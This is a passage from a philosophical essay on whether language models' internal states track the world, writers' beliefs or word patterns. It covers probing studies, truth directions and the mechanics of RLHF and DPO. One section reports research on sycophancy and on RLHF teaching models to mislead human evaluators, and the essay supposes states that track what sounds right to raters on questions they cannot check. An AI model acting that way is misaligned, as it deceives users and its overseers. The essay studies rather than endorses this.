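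A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Suppose half of all texts concern winter and half concern summer. "December", "January" and "ski" are 1.5 times as common as usual in the winter texts and half as common as usual in the summer ones, while "beach" has the opposite pattern. If only the season connects these words, then "December" and "ski" appear together more often than chance would predict, by a factor of

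(1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25

For "December" and "beach", the factor is (1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) ÷ 2, or 0.75. "January" has the same factors as "December", so their vectors will be similar even if the model has no record of the two months occurring together. In the real data, a few strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

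The season, like rain in the argument for world-tracking functions, is a single condition behind many different words. Karkada and colleagues say that the circles and maps originate in the "statistical symmetries of natural language", and a text-only theorist could cite this as support. But the seasons cause those symmetries, so the findings fit either account.

The modified objection therefore has some force for geography. But while the moves in a game of Othello determine the board exactly, a corpus reflects geography only roughly, because people also mention places together for reasons such as trade, fame and history. London and New York probably appear together far more often than most pairs of cities an ocean apart. Where the pattern of mentions differs from the map, researchers can ask which of the two a model's states match, and which match is useful to the model.

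### Changing a location or a capital

Probes alone can't show that a model uses its information about places. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of use in two models with fewer than two billion weights each: GPT-Neo, which predicts the next token, and DeBERTa-v2, which learned by filling in missing words. They first compared the distances between countries with the distances between the models' activations for those countries. The average correlation was weak, at about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Probes trained to find the coordinates of cities did better.

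Chen and colleagues then shifted the activations for a city so that the decoded position moved closer to the city's real position or further from it, and tested whether the models could name the city's country. Shifts away from the real position made the answers clearly worse. According to Williams, shifts towards it had a much smaller but still measurable benefit. Chen and colleagues suggested that the models were already close to the best they could do.

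So the models did use something connected with location. Williams has two reservations about concluding more than that. First, the researchers counted an answer as successful if it was true, but these models had only learned to predict words, so the right measure is how much probability they gave to the words that writers actually use. Second, the researchers targeted only the match with real geography, but the same shift may also have disturbed a match with word associations, and that could have caused the damage. Moving a city's activations towards those of cities in another country probably also moves them towards the words that people use about that country.

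In an experiment that Williams describes, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave language models a prompt that asked for the capital of France, answered "Paris", and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network added a vector to its activations, without which it would have produced "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When the researchers added this same vector as the model was about to name a different country, it produced "Beijing" instead of "China" and "Mogadishu" instead of "Somalia".

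The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. In many others it made the capital more probable, but not enough to make it the model's answer. The successes still suggest that the model has a fairly general mechanism for getting from a country to its capital, which is the sort that derived functions require.

The mechanism's function is harder to determine. Merullo and colleagues found that adding a vector also turned verbs into their past tense, and failed less often there than with capitals. Since the same kind of operation handles both a fact about English ("walk" becomes "walked") and a fact about the world (Warsaw is the capital of Poland), finding it in a model doesn't show whether the model is using facts about countries or the typical relation between one group of words and another.

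### Comparing geography with word statistics

Williams proposes an experiment that could separate these possibilities. Researchers would adjust a model's activations to match real geography more closely, separately adjust them to match the statistics of words more closely, and compare the effects on the model's predictions. If a base model's success depends on a state that corresponds to real capitals, improving the match with geography should help more in at least one layer. Researchers could also weaken each match and see which change harms predictions more. This may be easier if the model already predicts almost as well as it can.

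The test needs cases where the two matches differ. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, whose names probably appear more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. Suppose that, of the writers who complete "The capital of Australia is", 80% put "Canberra", 15% put "Sydney" and 5% put something else. The table shows the average loss for an unedited model and for three possible edits. (All the figures are invented.)

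| Edit | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Anything else | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Closer to the real capital | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Closer to the most associated city | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Exact match with what writers put | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The edit towards the real capital lowers the loss and the edit towards the most associated city raises it, so this result would support geography over simple association. But the last row shows a difficulty, which is that the loss measures agreement with text, so no edit can lower it further than an exact match with what writers put in that context. If "word statistics" includes everything about which words follow which in every context, matching those statistics will always give the lowest loss, even in a model that predicts by tracking real geography.

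Comparing geography with text statistics is fair only if researchers specify the statistics beforehand, such as how often two names appear near each other. If geography then explained the results better, that would show that the model uses more than those statistics. Someone who thinks the model tracks only text could still reply that it uses subtler statistics, such as what people write when the topic is capitals.

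Researchers could challenge that reply by making a single change and measuring many different predictions. Suppose they moved a model's state for a little-known town closer to the town's true position, and this improved its predictions about the weather there, the local time, the nearest airport and the languages people speak. The text-only account would then be a list of separate patterns, while the town's location would explain all the improvements, as in the earlier example of rain.

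Barenholtz comes close to Williams's test in one respect, by separating the two kinds of structure inside the same activations. Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from static word vectors, which reduced the probe's R² for places in Llama-2-7B from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Subtracting the same amount of variation in random directions had almost no effect. So most of the information the probe used was also available from word associations.

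Barenholtz removed everything that depended on which country a place was in, and trained a new probe on the rest. The probe could still order places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When Barenholtz also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has information about where places are within a country that these word vectors can't supply, though richer text statistics might.

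This study only decoded the activations, so it can't show which part of them the model uses. Chen and colleagues changed the activations but didn't separate geography from word associations. Combining the two methods would come very close to the experiment Williams has in mind. Researchers could shift only the leftover geographical part, then only the part that word vectors predict. They could then compare how much each shift changes the probability of the next word with the effect of random shifts of the same size.

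## Do pretrained states track facts, writers' beliefs or patterns of words?

Experiments that compare real geography with word statistics leave out writers' beliefs, which lie between the two. Paris is in France, nearly everyone who writes about Paris believes that it is, and so "Paris" appears in the same passages as "France" and "French". A state that helps a base model predict those passages will match the fact, the belief and the pattern of words, and theories of content disagree about which match gives the state its function.

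### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have argued about the same problem for decades, using the example of a frog that snaps at dark specks. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the case harder by supposing that all the flies in the frog's pond are small, dark and moving, and that nothing else there is. Snapping at flies then helped the frog's ancestors exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so natural selection seems unable to favour one description over the other. The descriptions still differ in what counts as an error. When somebody flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the frog's internal state is wrong if it means "fly" or "food", but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

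Even when some dark specks are not flies, a related difficulty is deciding which step in a chain of causes and effects gives the frog's detector its function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed it, which helped it survive and breed. Every step helps explain why frogs still have the detector. A language model's state for Paris has a similar chain. The city's location shapes what people believe, their beliefs shape what they write, and matching what they write lowers the loss.

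### Three verdicts on "Paris is in France"

Suppose a base model has a state that becomes active when a passage is about Paris and makes the model's predictions consistent with Paris being in France. On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents the kind of thing that selection favoured the system for responding to. A frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement. Selection can't have favoured them for responding to nutritional value, because they never have. So the frog's state means roughly "small, dark, moving thing". A frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that tries to catch its own leg has.

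Neander needs a further clause, because the frog also responds to the light that objects reflect. The clause excludes the light because the frog responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects. In the language model, the words of the passage correspond to the light. But pretraining favours responding to earlier words because this helps to predict later ones, and it's hard to see why that would make responding to a city the aim. On Neander's theory, the model's states therefore seem to track only the nearest suitable cause, which is the wording itself or, at most, the belief that produced the wording.

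This verdict is least secure in its step from words to beliefs. A defender of world-tracking could say that earlier words help predict later ones only because both have a common cause, and that the network responds to the words as a means of responding to that cause, which might be Paris's location. Another problem is that flies come and go, whereas Paris has been in France for as long as the corpus has existed, so training could not have favoured a state that switches on when Paris is in France and off when it isn't. Neander also offered the theory only for perception, which is very different from learning a lasting fact from text.

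Ruth Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the state. The state's content is the condition that had to hold for its users to perform their function in the normal way on the past occasions that mattered for selection. The frog's tongue and the muscles that move it have the function of getting food, and they succeeded when food was there. So the state means "food", and it is mistaken when a pellet triggers it.

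The later layers of a language model can count as users of the representations that earlier layers produce. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) allows the user of a representation to be part of the same individual as its producer, and allows the user's purpose to be producing further representations. In vision, one mechanism detects edges and another uses its output to build up whole objects. The later layers of a transformer use the activations of earlier ones in a similar way. The division between producer and user is less clean than in the frog, where the tongue is the user, since nearly every layer both uses what earlier layers produced and produces something for later ones.

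If the later layers' function is to give high probabilities to the right words, the state for Paris helped them when the writer believed that Paris was in France, or at least wrote as if it were, whether or not it was. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give most of their eagle calls at clouds and aeroplanes. The call still means "eagle", because looking up benefits the monkeys only when there is an eagle, however rarely that happens. By contrast, the state for Paris is almost always true, but its benefit comes from its agreement with the writer.

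Millikan's theory also has trouble with lasting facts. The frog's success depends on oxygen too, but the theory shouldn't imply that the frog's state means "there is oxygen here". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters reply that a state's content includes only conditions specific to it, which don't normally hold when the state is absent. By that rule, Paris's location is a background condition like oxygen, because Paris is in France whether or not the model's state is active. One way out is to consider a whole set of states. Millikan holds that representations belong to sets, and that a rule pairs each member of a set with a condition, as a rule pairs bee dances with places. If a model has a state for each city, its later layers might depend on a rule that pairs those states with the right countries. That rule would give the state for Paris its content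 even though Paris's location never changes. However, a rule based on where writers think cities are would make nearly all the same pairings, so the pairings would give little reason to think that the states track facts rather than writers' beliefs.

Nicholas Shea's theory doesn't require a division into producers and users. On his account, what a system's internal states represent depends on which of their relations to other things best explains how the system achieved the outcomes that selection or learning stabilised. For the frog, on Williams's reading, that relation is to flies or to food. For a base model, the outcome is a probable next word, and the relation that explains success could be to geography, to writers' beliefs or to word patterns. Shea's theory is therefore the most favourable to the world-tracking view, but applying it to a particular state requires examining that state.

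The argument is weakest in its use of the word "best". A writer's belief about where Paris is explains the writer's words more directly than the city's actual location does. But a corpus has millions of writers, and the location explains why their beliefs agree. Which explanation is better seems to depend on what happens when writers are wrong.

### A weather corpus with false reports

In the original weather corpus, each document drew its ten sentences from eight phrasings about rain or eight about sun, and every report was true. Now suppose, again purely as an illustration, that one document in ten is false throughout, because the reporter never left the office, guessed wrong and kept to the story. The last sentence always shows which eight phrasings the reporter is using, so a model that goes by it has a loss of 3 bits on each later sentence. A model that somehow knew the actual weather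 and nothing else would do worse. It would have to share a probability of 0.9 among the eight phrasings that fit the weather and 0.1 among the other eight, and its average loss would be

3 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.47 bits

Suppose instead that every reporter goes outside, but each sentence has a one-in-ten chance of describing the wrong weather, independently of the others. Predicting the next sentence from the actual weather gives the same loss of 3.47 bits. Predicting it from the last sentence now works less well, because the two sentences belong to the same group only if both are right or both are wrong. That has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, which gives a loss of 3.68 bits.

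| What the model goes by | One document in ten is false throughout | One sentence in ten is false, independently |
|---|---|---|
| The last sentence | 3.00 bits | 3.68 bits |
| The actual weather | 3.47 bits | 3.47 bits |

Training favours a state that tracks the report in one corpus and a state that tracks the common cause of the sentences in the other, even though the training algorithm and the overall error rate are the same. Whether pretraining favours facts or beliefs therefore depends on how errors are distributed in the corpus. Slips of the pen are scattered, but a writer's mistaken beliefs last for a whole document, and popular misconceptions spread over many documents. If every reporter in the region relied on the same faulty forecast, a state that tracked the actual weather would not help predict what they wrote.

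A sceptic will reply that even with scattered errors, the model has access only to sentences, not to the weather, so its state may track the majority of reports instead. By the tenth sentence, counting the rain and sun sentences so far and going with the larger group gives an average loss of 3.47 bits, the same to two decimal places as knowing the weather.

In about one document in 1,100, though, most of the first nine sentences are wrong. The tenth sentence will still fit the actual weather nine times out of ten, so a state that matches the majority leads to a bad prediction there. This suggests that matching the majority was useful only because the majority is nearly always right about the weather. With documents that are false throughout, by contrast, matching the weather is useful only where the report is true. The sceptic can still say that the state tracks "the kind of sentence this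 document tends to contain", which no prediction in this corpus could separate from the weather, but that is no longer a count of any words the reporter wrote.

### Truth as a clue to what comes next

Writers who make one false claim are often more likely to make others. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) assume that true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones. They argue that pretraining therefore favors states that separate true statements from false ones.

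To check this against real text, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. About 2.1% of the labelled events were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A true report that a bridge did not collapse therefore contains a "false" event.

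Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial corpus in which each example names two subjects and gives an attribute for each, such as a country's capital and then a politician's nationality. In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that can tell from the first attribute which sort of example it has will predict the second one better. When there are very many possible attributes, the saving in bits is

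H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit if half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to separate true examples from false ones. With 99% true examples, it memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches, and at that stage it still predicted them confidently after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement. The separation still appeared when 99.9% of examples were true, but not when all of them were.

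The network seems to do this by retrieving the attribute it has memorised for the subject and comparing it with the one in the text. If they match, they largely cancel out, leaving a smaller vector. Rescaling the activations to a standard length then magnifies everything else in them and makes the next prediction sharper. If the attributes differ, nothing cancels and the prediction is flatter.

So the network has memorised associations between subjects and attributes, and it also has a state that registers whether the present text agrees with them. That state's function is fairly clearly to track whether the writer is reliable, which it could not do without the associations. Tracking writers therefore doesn't always exclude tracking facts, since a model may need something like the facts to tell one kind of writer from another.

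A pretrained Llama model with eight billion weights apparently still contained the information needed for a correct answer when its output followed unreliable text. Ravfogel and colleagues had the model complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Yet in the middle and later layers, a linear probe could separate true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the activations in one layer along the line from the average false sentence to the average true one, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. Williams had described a similar case, but only as a possibility, in which a model starts from real geography and adjusts its answer to suit an ignorant writer.

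### True, or what most writers say?

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that language models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, and conclude that it can arise "without any built-in semantics". This extends the sceptic's reply about the weather to a whole corpus. In their artificial examples, the errors were random and spread over hundreds of attributes, so the majority could hardly be wrong. Real errors cluster on particular wrong answers. For example, many people who get Australia's capital wrong say Sydney, and hardly any say Dubbo. If most texts in a corpus gave Sydney as the capital, a model would presumably memorise that, and a writer who correctly put Canberra would look unreliable.

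That last consequence may not follow, though, because writers who get one thing right tend to get others right too. In an invented example, 60 of 100 writers are careless and say Australia's capital is Sydney, while 40 are careful and say Canberra. All 100 then answer a second question with two possible answers, which 95% of the careful writers and 60% of the careless ones get right. A model that ignores the first answer can only use the overall rate of 74%, and its loss on the second answer averages 0.83 bits. A model that treats "Canberra" as a sign of a careful writer has an average loss of 0.70 bits. Grouping "Canberra" with true answers to other questions therefore improves prediction, even though most writers say Sydney.

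Pretraining could in this way produce a state that matches the minority's view where the minority is right. The sceptic can say that such a state tracks what careful writers say, but careful writers share no single style or opinion, and their answers are alike in being mostly true. If a large group of writers were wrong about everything in the same way, a model would need a state for them too, and the loss would not indicate which group's answers were true.

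A model could recognise careful writers more simply by their style. Ravfogel and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by Nitish Joshi and colleagues that models learn to imitate different *personas*, or kinds of writer, some truthful and some not. An encyclopaedic tone may indicate one kind and a casual social-media tone another. The artificial examples contained no stylistic clues, so a network can learn to separate true from false without them. Ordinary text contains many such clues, and they may be easier to learn. If so, a probe for truth might be detecting an encyclopaedic tone.

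Common misconceptions would be a better test than the usual lists of capitals and languages, which most writers get right. Researchers could train a probe on uncontroversial statements, then apply it to a base model's activations for popular errors and the unpopular truths that correct them, all written in the same plain style. The probe should classify the errors as true if the state it detects tracks majority opinion, but it might not if that state depends on which other writers make the claim.

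### How well truth probes hold up

Other research has looked at whether probes detect truth or only how plausible a statement sounds. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights had to judge statements against premises. It answered "yes" every time, which is no better than chance, but a probe on its activations scored 0.962, where guessing would score 0.5. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.817, so much of the success came from the statements alone.

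The most informative cases swapped the roles in a sentence, which changes who did what to whom without changing the words. On these cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. On negated statements, however, a probe that never had the premises reached 0.933. The role swaps are good evidence that a model can register more than plausibility or a list of words. But the model registers agreement with the premises, which are themselves text. The result also bears on pretraining only if the model had no later training.

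*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts a finding by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler that truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Truth and falsehood can still be separated, but only with a second direction in the activations that distinguishes affirmative sentences from negative ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model has to recall a fact, and that they fail when judging a statement requires the model to work out and store intermediate results.

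*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests four families of models on statements reworded to keep their meaning but look less and less like pretraining text. It concludes that representations of truth depend on "superficial resemblance" to that text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes both the usual method and the results. Most probes sort statements into true and false, but for some statements a model has no adequate support either way. The paper argues that the common linear probes don't find a reliable direction for truth once "neither" is an option.

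These failures don't by themselves show that the states lack the function of tracking facts, since a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping. But the pattern of failure matters on Shea's theory. If a state stops working when the wording becomes unfamiliar but the facts stay the same, familiar wording explains its past successes at least as well as the facts do. Failure on multi-step problems is weaker evidence against a fact-tracking function, because a model can't register the truth of an answer it hasn't worked out.

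### Contents with no human name

Perhaps none of the three candidates is exactly right. Some philosophers accept that the frog's state is indeterminate between "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman has recently argued that this indeterminacy is no worse than ordinary vagueness and needn't extend to human beliefs. A base model's state for Paris could be indeterminate in the same harmless way, because the fact, the writers' beliefs and the wording agreed in nearly all the text that shaped it.

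Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may not match human categories and could even be "partly or fully alien". Neither frogs nor people have a history that resembles being corrected on trillions of words, and the model's conditions for success are just as unfamiliar.

The states that truth probes find may track a feature that no ordinary term describes. They work for recalled facts, need a separate adjustment for negation and falter when the wording is odd, which doesn't match how people use "true", "widely believed" or "often written". The feature that pretraining favoured might be something like agreement with what dependable texts on a subject usually take for granted, though even that is an attempt to describe it in human terms. Whether a state tracks such a feature successfully could still depend partly on conditions outside language. A researcher who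 trains probes only on labels such as "true" and "false" will find the part of the feature that overlaps with those labels, and may mistake that part for the whole.

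## Does preference fine-tuning supply functions that concern the world?

Pretraining strengthens whatever helps a base model match its corpus, whether or not the corpus is right. Preference fine-tuning measures success differently. People compare the model's answers, and one thing they can compare is whether the answers are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this difference. It goes roughly like this:

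1. An internal state represents something in the world only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing.
2. Some fine-tuning favours answers because they are accurate, and their accuracy depends on conditions outside language.
3. A state that carries information about Poland helps a model give accurate answers about Poland, so this training favours the state for carrying that information.
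4. The state therefore has a world-involving function.

Williams makes a parallel claim about the task of the whole model. People can rate an answer lower because it is false, and its falsity then helps cause the model's later dispositions. On this view, fine-tuning selects partly for truth, which is a by-product of what pretraining selects for.

### From a comparison to a change in the weights

The best-known method of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, the model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people choose between them. For example, a judge might prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków" as an answer to "What is the capital of Poland?"

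Developers then train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If "Warsaw" scores 2.0 and "Kraków" scores 0.5, the predicted probability that a judge will choose "Warsaw" is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The judge chose "Warsaw", so the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, and gradient descent moves the scores slightly further apart.

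Finally, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. In a common version, the algorithm divides the answer's new probability by its original probability, takes the natural logarithm, and subtracts β times the result from the score. If β is 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 and has become 148 times as probable (e⁵) counts as 2.0 − 0.5, or 1.5. No person sees most of these answers, because the reward model scores them in place of human judges.

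Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a reward model. Developers keep an unchanged copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and train the other copy directly on the judged pairs. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))])

Here w is the answer the judges preferred and l is the one they rejected. After the prompt, the model now gives w probability π(w), and the reference model gives it probability π_ref(w). The expression in square brackets is how much the log-probability of w has risen relative to that of l since training began, measured in nats (natural-log units).

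The two models start out identical, so the gain is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. With β at 0.1, a gain of 10 nats, which multiplies the preferred answer's advantage by about 22,000, lowers the loss to −log σ(1), or 0.313. The loss depends only on the relative change, so it would fall even if both answers became less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability fell by a larger factor.

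### Judges who rank only by accuracy

To illustrate their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine applying DPO to a model that can already follow instructions. Judges rank its answers solely by how much truth and how few falsehoods they contain, and DPO then makes the more accurate answers more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this process selects internal states for enabling the model to be accurate, and that the standard of success is whether the answers match the world.

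If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, pretraining would keep favouring "Warsaw" for as long as most writers still wrote "Warsaw". But if the judges checked official records and preferred "Kraków", DPO would raise the probability of "Kraków" relative to "Warsaw" from the first update.

The new standard also affects Williams's proposed experiment on geography and word statistics. In the earlier invented example, 80% of writers gave Australia's capital as Canberra. Suppose an edit raises the model's probability for "Canberra" from 0.60 to 0.95, lowers "Sydney" from 0.30 to 0.03 and leaves 0.02 for everything else. The average loss rises from 0.70 to 0.76, so the edit makes the model worse at predicting text, although the model gives the true answer far more often. Williams argues that researchers should measure a fine-tuned model's success by whether its answers are true, and says this could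 change the conclusion about which match the model exploits.

A chatbot might get most capital cities right by relying on associations between words, without having states that track the world. Williams therefore treats the chatbot's task only as an additional reason to expect such states. The third step of the argument needs evidence about the particular state. It also needs evidence about what DPO changes, because Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO merely shifts a model's activations in a few directions, altering its behaviour but not its beliefs.

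### Swapping the labels

The world affects a DPO update only through the judges' choices. Nothing in the formula refers to Poland. If a clerk accidentally swaps the labels "preferred" and "rejected", the gradient of the loss with respect to the gain changes from −0.05 to +0.05, whichever city is the capital, so the first update reverses exactly.

When judges disagree about a pair, training pushes the gain towards a value that reflects how many of them chose each answer. If a proportion *a* prefers the true answer, and no other comparison affects the result, the true answer's gain settles at

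gain = (1/β) × log(a / (1 − a))

| Judges who prefer the true answer | Its gain on the false answer, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22.0 nats |
| 73% | 9.9 nats |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −4.1 nats |

This closely resembles pretraining, where the probability of "Warsaw" approaches the share of writers who use it. A sceptic could say that fine-tuning only replaces writers with judges. That would support the claim in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human beliefs.

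But truth has a different role in the two processes. Writers never assess the model's output, whereas a judge does, and may look up the facts and reject an answer because it is false. The answer's truth is then a step between the answer and its reward, as food is a step between a frog's snap and its offspring. (In DPO, the judged answers may have come from an earlier version of the model or from another model. This shouldn't matter much, since functions belong to kinds, and these are answers of the kind the model might give.)

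As in the weather corpus with false reports, training will favour the truth if the judges' errors are scattered, and will favour a misconception if most of the judges share it. But developers can choose knowledgeable judges, give them reference works and discard questions that nobody can settle. Doing this for every sentence in a pretraining corpus would be much harder.

### A borrowed connection to the world

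Cojocariu, who objects that training selects language models only for linguistic adequacy, accepts that both gradient descent and RLHF involve real selection. But a frog's survival sets the standard for its states, while raters set the standard for a language model's. A rater compares an answer with their own beliefs, and the result reaches the model as a single number. On Cojocariu's view, the rater is connected to the world, and the model is connected to it only through the rater. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call language models' complete dependence on human mediation "a substantial difference from the biological case".

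A defender can reply that selection can give a system functions even when somebody else applies the standard. Pointers are dogs that freeze facing hidden birds, and hunters bred the dogs that did this well. The dog doesn't eat the bird, and its chance of breeding depended on what a hunter believed about its performance. Even so, its pointing has the function of indicating birds, and it makes a mistake if it points at an empty bush.

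Cojocariu could answer that the pointer smells the bird, whereas the model has only text. But that objection is about the source of the model's information, and people also get most of their information about enriched uranium from others. A chatbot does lack both the pointer's senses and the frog's stake in the outcome, and no animal in these examples lacks both. But if neither is necessary on its own, anyone who thinks that lacking both rules out functions that concern the world has to explain why.

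Cojocariu also imagines settlers taking a language model trained on Earth to Mars, where "outside" means a lethal vacuum. The settlers' language soon adapts, but the model still generates advice to step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states vary with text about a world and not with the world itself, so they would change only after the settlers' new writing entered a training corpus.

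That is a fair description of a base model, but the settlers could also fine-tune theirs. They would reject the advice because following it would kill them, and their ratings could correct it long before they had written enough for a new corpus. The bad advice also doesn't show that the model's states were only ever about text. A frog in a pond full of lead pellets would keep snapping at them, and a teleosemanticist who thinks its state means "food" would say the frog was mistaken.

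Cojocariu's objection also depends on a broader view that living organisms achieve connection to the world through experience, before language. Anyone who accepts this view will think that no amount of rating a model's outputs can supply that connection. But they will then also have to reject teleosemantics as an account of the connection, not just its application to fine-tuning.

### When raters reward pleasing errors

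In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to slight movements that questioners made when it reached the right number. The horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Rewarding the horse for correct answers had strengthened its sensitivity to people's movements.

Preference fine-tuning can go wrong in a similar way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had between three and ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing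 these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming.

If a state wins comparisons by making answers agreeable, whether or not they are true, its function is to please. But this needn't apply to every state in the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that judges choosing between accurate answers and agreeable but false ones pick the accurate answer 80% of the time on questions they can check and 30% of the time on questions they can't. At a β of 0.1, training pushes the accurate answer's gain towards 13.9 nats on the checkable questions and −8.5 nats on the others. A model that can tell these questions apart will do best by tracking the facts where judges can check them and the judges' opinions elsewhere.

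The argument from post-training is most convincing for matters that raters can check. A chatbot's state for Warsaw might have the function of tracking Warsaw, while its states for obscure medical questions have the function of tracking what sounds right to a rater.

### Accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness

Coelho Mollo and Millière's example concerns only accuracy, but developers usually also want answers to be helpful and harmless. Helpfulness often depends on the world. For instance, a cake recipe is helpful only if the cake rises. But raters seldom test the recipe, so they may reward recipes that only look as if they would work.

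Harmlessness is more mixed, because only some harmless answers depend on facts about the world. If someone asks whether they can mix bleach with ammonia, a harmless answer has to reflect that the mixture gives off toxic gas. On other questions, a model can avoid harm by refusing whenever certain words appear in the prompt. The state that triggers those refusals could have a text-only function, and so could states that make answers shorter or more polite. A model tuned only for politeness would probably gain no world-involving functions, because preference fine-tuning can supply them only when the preferences depend on the world.

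Mixing standards such as truth and politeness would not necessarily prevent a state from getting a function that concerns the world, because functions belong to particular states. Training on comparisons between true and false answers about Poland consistently reinforces a state that tracks Poland's capital, even if training on comparisons between polite and rude answers does not.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the people it deals with can sanction it. In their view, base models' outputs lack descriptive functions. Tuning for "groundedness" or "correctness" may supply these functions, but nobody can sanction the tuned models, so they don't make assertions either. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) uses this work to support the view that being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's proper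 function. It also points out that people who worry about chatbots "hallucinating" already assume that some chatbot outputs present things as facts.

Whether anyone can sanction a model doesn't affect whether its states represent the world. Nobody can sanction a thermometer, but it is still supposed to show the temperature. The difference between groundedness and correctness matters more. In AI development, a grounded answer is usually one that reliable sources support. If the sources name the wrong capital for a country, a grounded answer repeats the mistake. Training for groundedness could therefore favour states that track the contents of documents, while training for correctness would penalise the mistake if the judges recognised it.

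A chatbot's sentences might have the function of informing people even if the internal states that produce them track only words. Butlin's original argument against base models would rule this out, since a chatbot whose task is to be correct about capitals needs information about capitals. But someone who defends base models by denying that a system's task settles what its states represent can't use that argument for chatbots.

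### Training on example answers

Before preference tuning, developers usually *instruction-tune* a base model by training it on instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the tokens of supplied text, with the same form of loss as in pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that instruction tuning only demonstrates what to do, whereas preference tuning also teaches a model to distinguish better responses from worse ones.

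Suppose the example answer to the question about Poland is "Warsaw", and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.5, "It's Warsaw" 0.4 and "Kraków" 0.1. The loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the model stopped answering "Kraków" and gave "It's Warsaw" a probability of 0.5 instead, it would always be right, but the loss would still be 0.69. The loss on this example doesn't distinguish a false answer from a true one in different words, but a judge comparing the two would.

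The distinction could matter across many examples. Different people will phrase the answer differently, and if they are careful, nearly all the phrasings will be true. Developers may also remove examples that contain mistakes. Truth then helps explain which answers the model learns from, although its influence comes before training starts.

If instruction tuning on examples screened for truth is enough to give a model's states functions that concern the world, it is hard to see why pretraining on carefully checked text wouldn't be, since an encyclopaedia's editors also delete false sentences because they are false. Some pretraining might then suffice, depending on who selected the text and why. A stricter view requires that the model's own kind of answer succeed or fail because of its truth, which is a reason to exclude both instruction tuning and pretraining on checked text. On this view,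 people must assess such answers, whatever the training stage is called.

### Tests and proof checkers

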